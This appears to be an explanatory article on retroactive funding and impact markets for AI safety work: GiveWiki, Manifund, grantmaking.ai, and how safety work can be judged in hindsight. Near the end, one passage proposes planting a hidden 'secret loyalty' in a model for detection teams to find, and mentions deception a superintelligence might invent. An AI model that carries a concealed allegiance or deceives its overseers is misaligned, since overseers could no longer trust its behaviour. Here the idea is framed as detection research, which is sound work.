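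By October 2023, about 50 donors with combined budgets of $614,401 had said they wanted to use the recommendations. GiveWiki estimated that a participant could probably redirect less than 10% of this (about $61,000).

The platform also had too few evaluators. GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* lists 106 projects on the platform, but only two pieces of work received more than two evaluations, so the organisers abandoned the scores for individual pieces of work and used the evaluators' overall ratings of each project. AI Safety Events, which ran gatherings for researchers, came second in these ratings but missed the list of top recommendations because too few of its donors had recorded their gifts. In April 2024 the platform reopened to all causes, as Drescher announced in *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact*.

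### Which schemes really pay for results?

Most of the money in these communities still funds future work. While Manifund waited for the results of the 2023 trial, it started giving experts budgets to hand out as ordinary grants, and this soon grew much larger than its certificate rounds. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants totalling $5.1 million. Only one of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle has "retroactive" in its title, and it paid about $1,000 towards presenting a poster at a workshop.

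The $1 million round on grantmaking.ai in 2026 was also mainly prospective. Reviewers chose people and projects based on their plans, though they would consider past work when someone wanted to change careers or explore an idea. The exception was $100,000 set aside for the people who wrote the best comments on applications. This rewarded work they had already done, but they would receive the money as budgets to give away rather than as income.

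Anton Makiievskyi, who paid for the round, had tried something similar in 2024. He funded the 24 volunteers and gave one of them an extra $5,000 to allocate after noticing the volunteer's thoughtful comments.

| Scheme | Money | Did funders pay for finished work? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact purchase, 2015 | $10,000 planned | Yes |
| Forecasting trial, 2023 | $31,125 offered for certificates | Yes, apart from some unfinished projects |
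| GiveWiki, 2023 | No prize money | No, but evaluators scored finished work |
| Alexander's certificate market, 2024 | About $50,000 invested | Planned for 2025 |
| Manifund's expert budgets, 2023 onwards | $5.1 million | Almost never |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | $1 million | Only for comments, with $100,000 in budgets to give away |

In 2026 one of Manifund's founders proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. In *What happened to impact markets*, he concedes that small tests "didn't pan out" because they need too much skilled attention for the sums involved. He still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. One reader replied that people have little incentive to do good work if they aren't sure anyone will pay for it. In the discussion, the founder acknowledged that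 Manifund had never done "really large retro funding".

For now he would prefer more safety groups to set up as companies. Small funders could buy shares at the start, and large ones could later pay prizes or buy the shares at a higher price. Courts and investors already know how companies work, so this removes a lot of the confusion. The main flaw remains, because a share price can't fall below zero either, although people can at least sue a company. Many leading safety groups are also nonprofits, which can't sell shares.

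### Can anyone judge safety work in hindsight?

Retroactive funding relies on results being easier to judge than plans. This may not be true of work that prevents a catastrophe, because success looks the same as if there had never been a danger. People still argue about whether fixing the Y2K bug averted a disaster or little would have happened without the fixes.

A funder doesn't learn much by waiting longer. Suppose a project either lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% or does nothing, and a funder thinks the two are equally likely. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 96% if the project works and 95% if it doesn't. After ten years without one, the funder's confidence that the project worked should have risen only from 50% to about 53%, even though the project was enormously valuable if it did work.

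Funders can judge smaller results along the way, such as whether other researchers use a tool or whether a training programme's graduates find jobs in the field. These results show that the work was competent and wanted, but not that it made AI safer. Judgements about safety can also change. A funder looking back in 2022 might have paid generously for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but one who shares Nielsen's view that it sped up dangerous progress might consider that payment a mistake.

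Abramovitch, who had been impressed by the Indian project, complained in September 2025 that AI safety funders put very little effort into measuring impact. In Manifund's *The Fox Says*, he started with YouTube channels because their figures were the easiest to collect. He calculated how many minutes people watched per dollar spent and proposed adjusting the result for quality. If funders paid according to such figures, researchers would have a reason to make videos instead of doing work that is harder to measure.

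Retroactive payment is more promising where somebody already knows the right answer. Organisers could train a model to hide a secret loyalty, give the model to several teams and pay those that find the loyalty. The judges would not need a theory about the future. A method that detects planted deception might still miss the kind a superintelligence would invent, so funders would have to pay for work on that problem in advance.

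Manifund's founder has half-seriously answered the problem of judgement by writing that "the final retro buyer of impact will be God", or else an aligned superintelligence, which might be wise enough to work out who had helped and rich enough to pay them. Investors would have to trust it to pay them even though it had never promised to.
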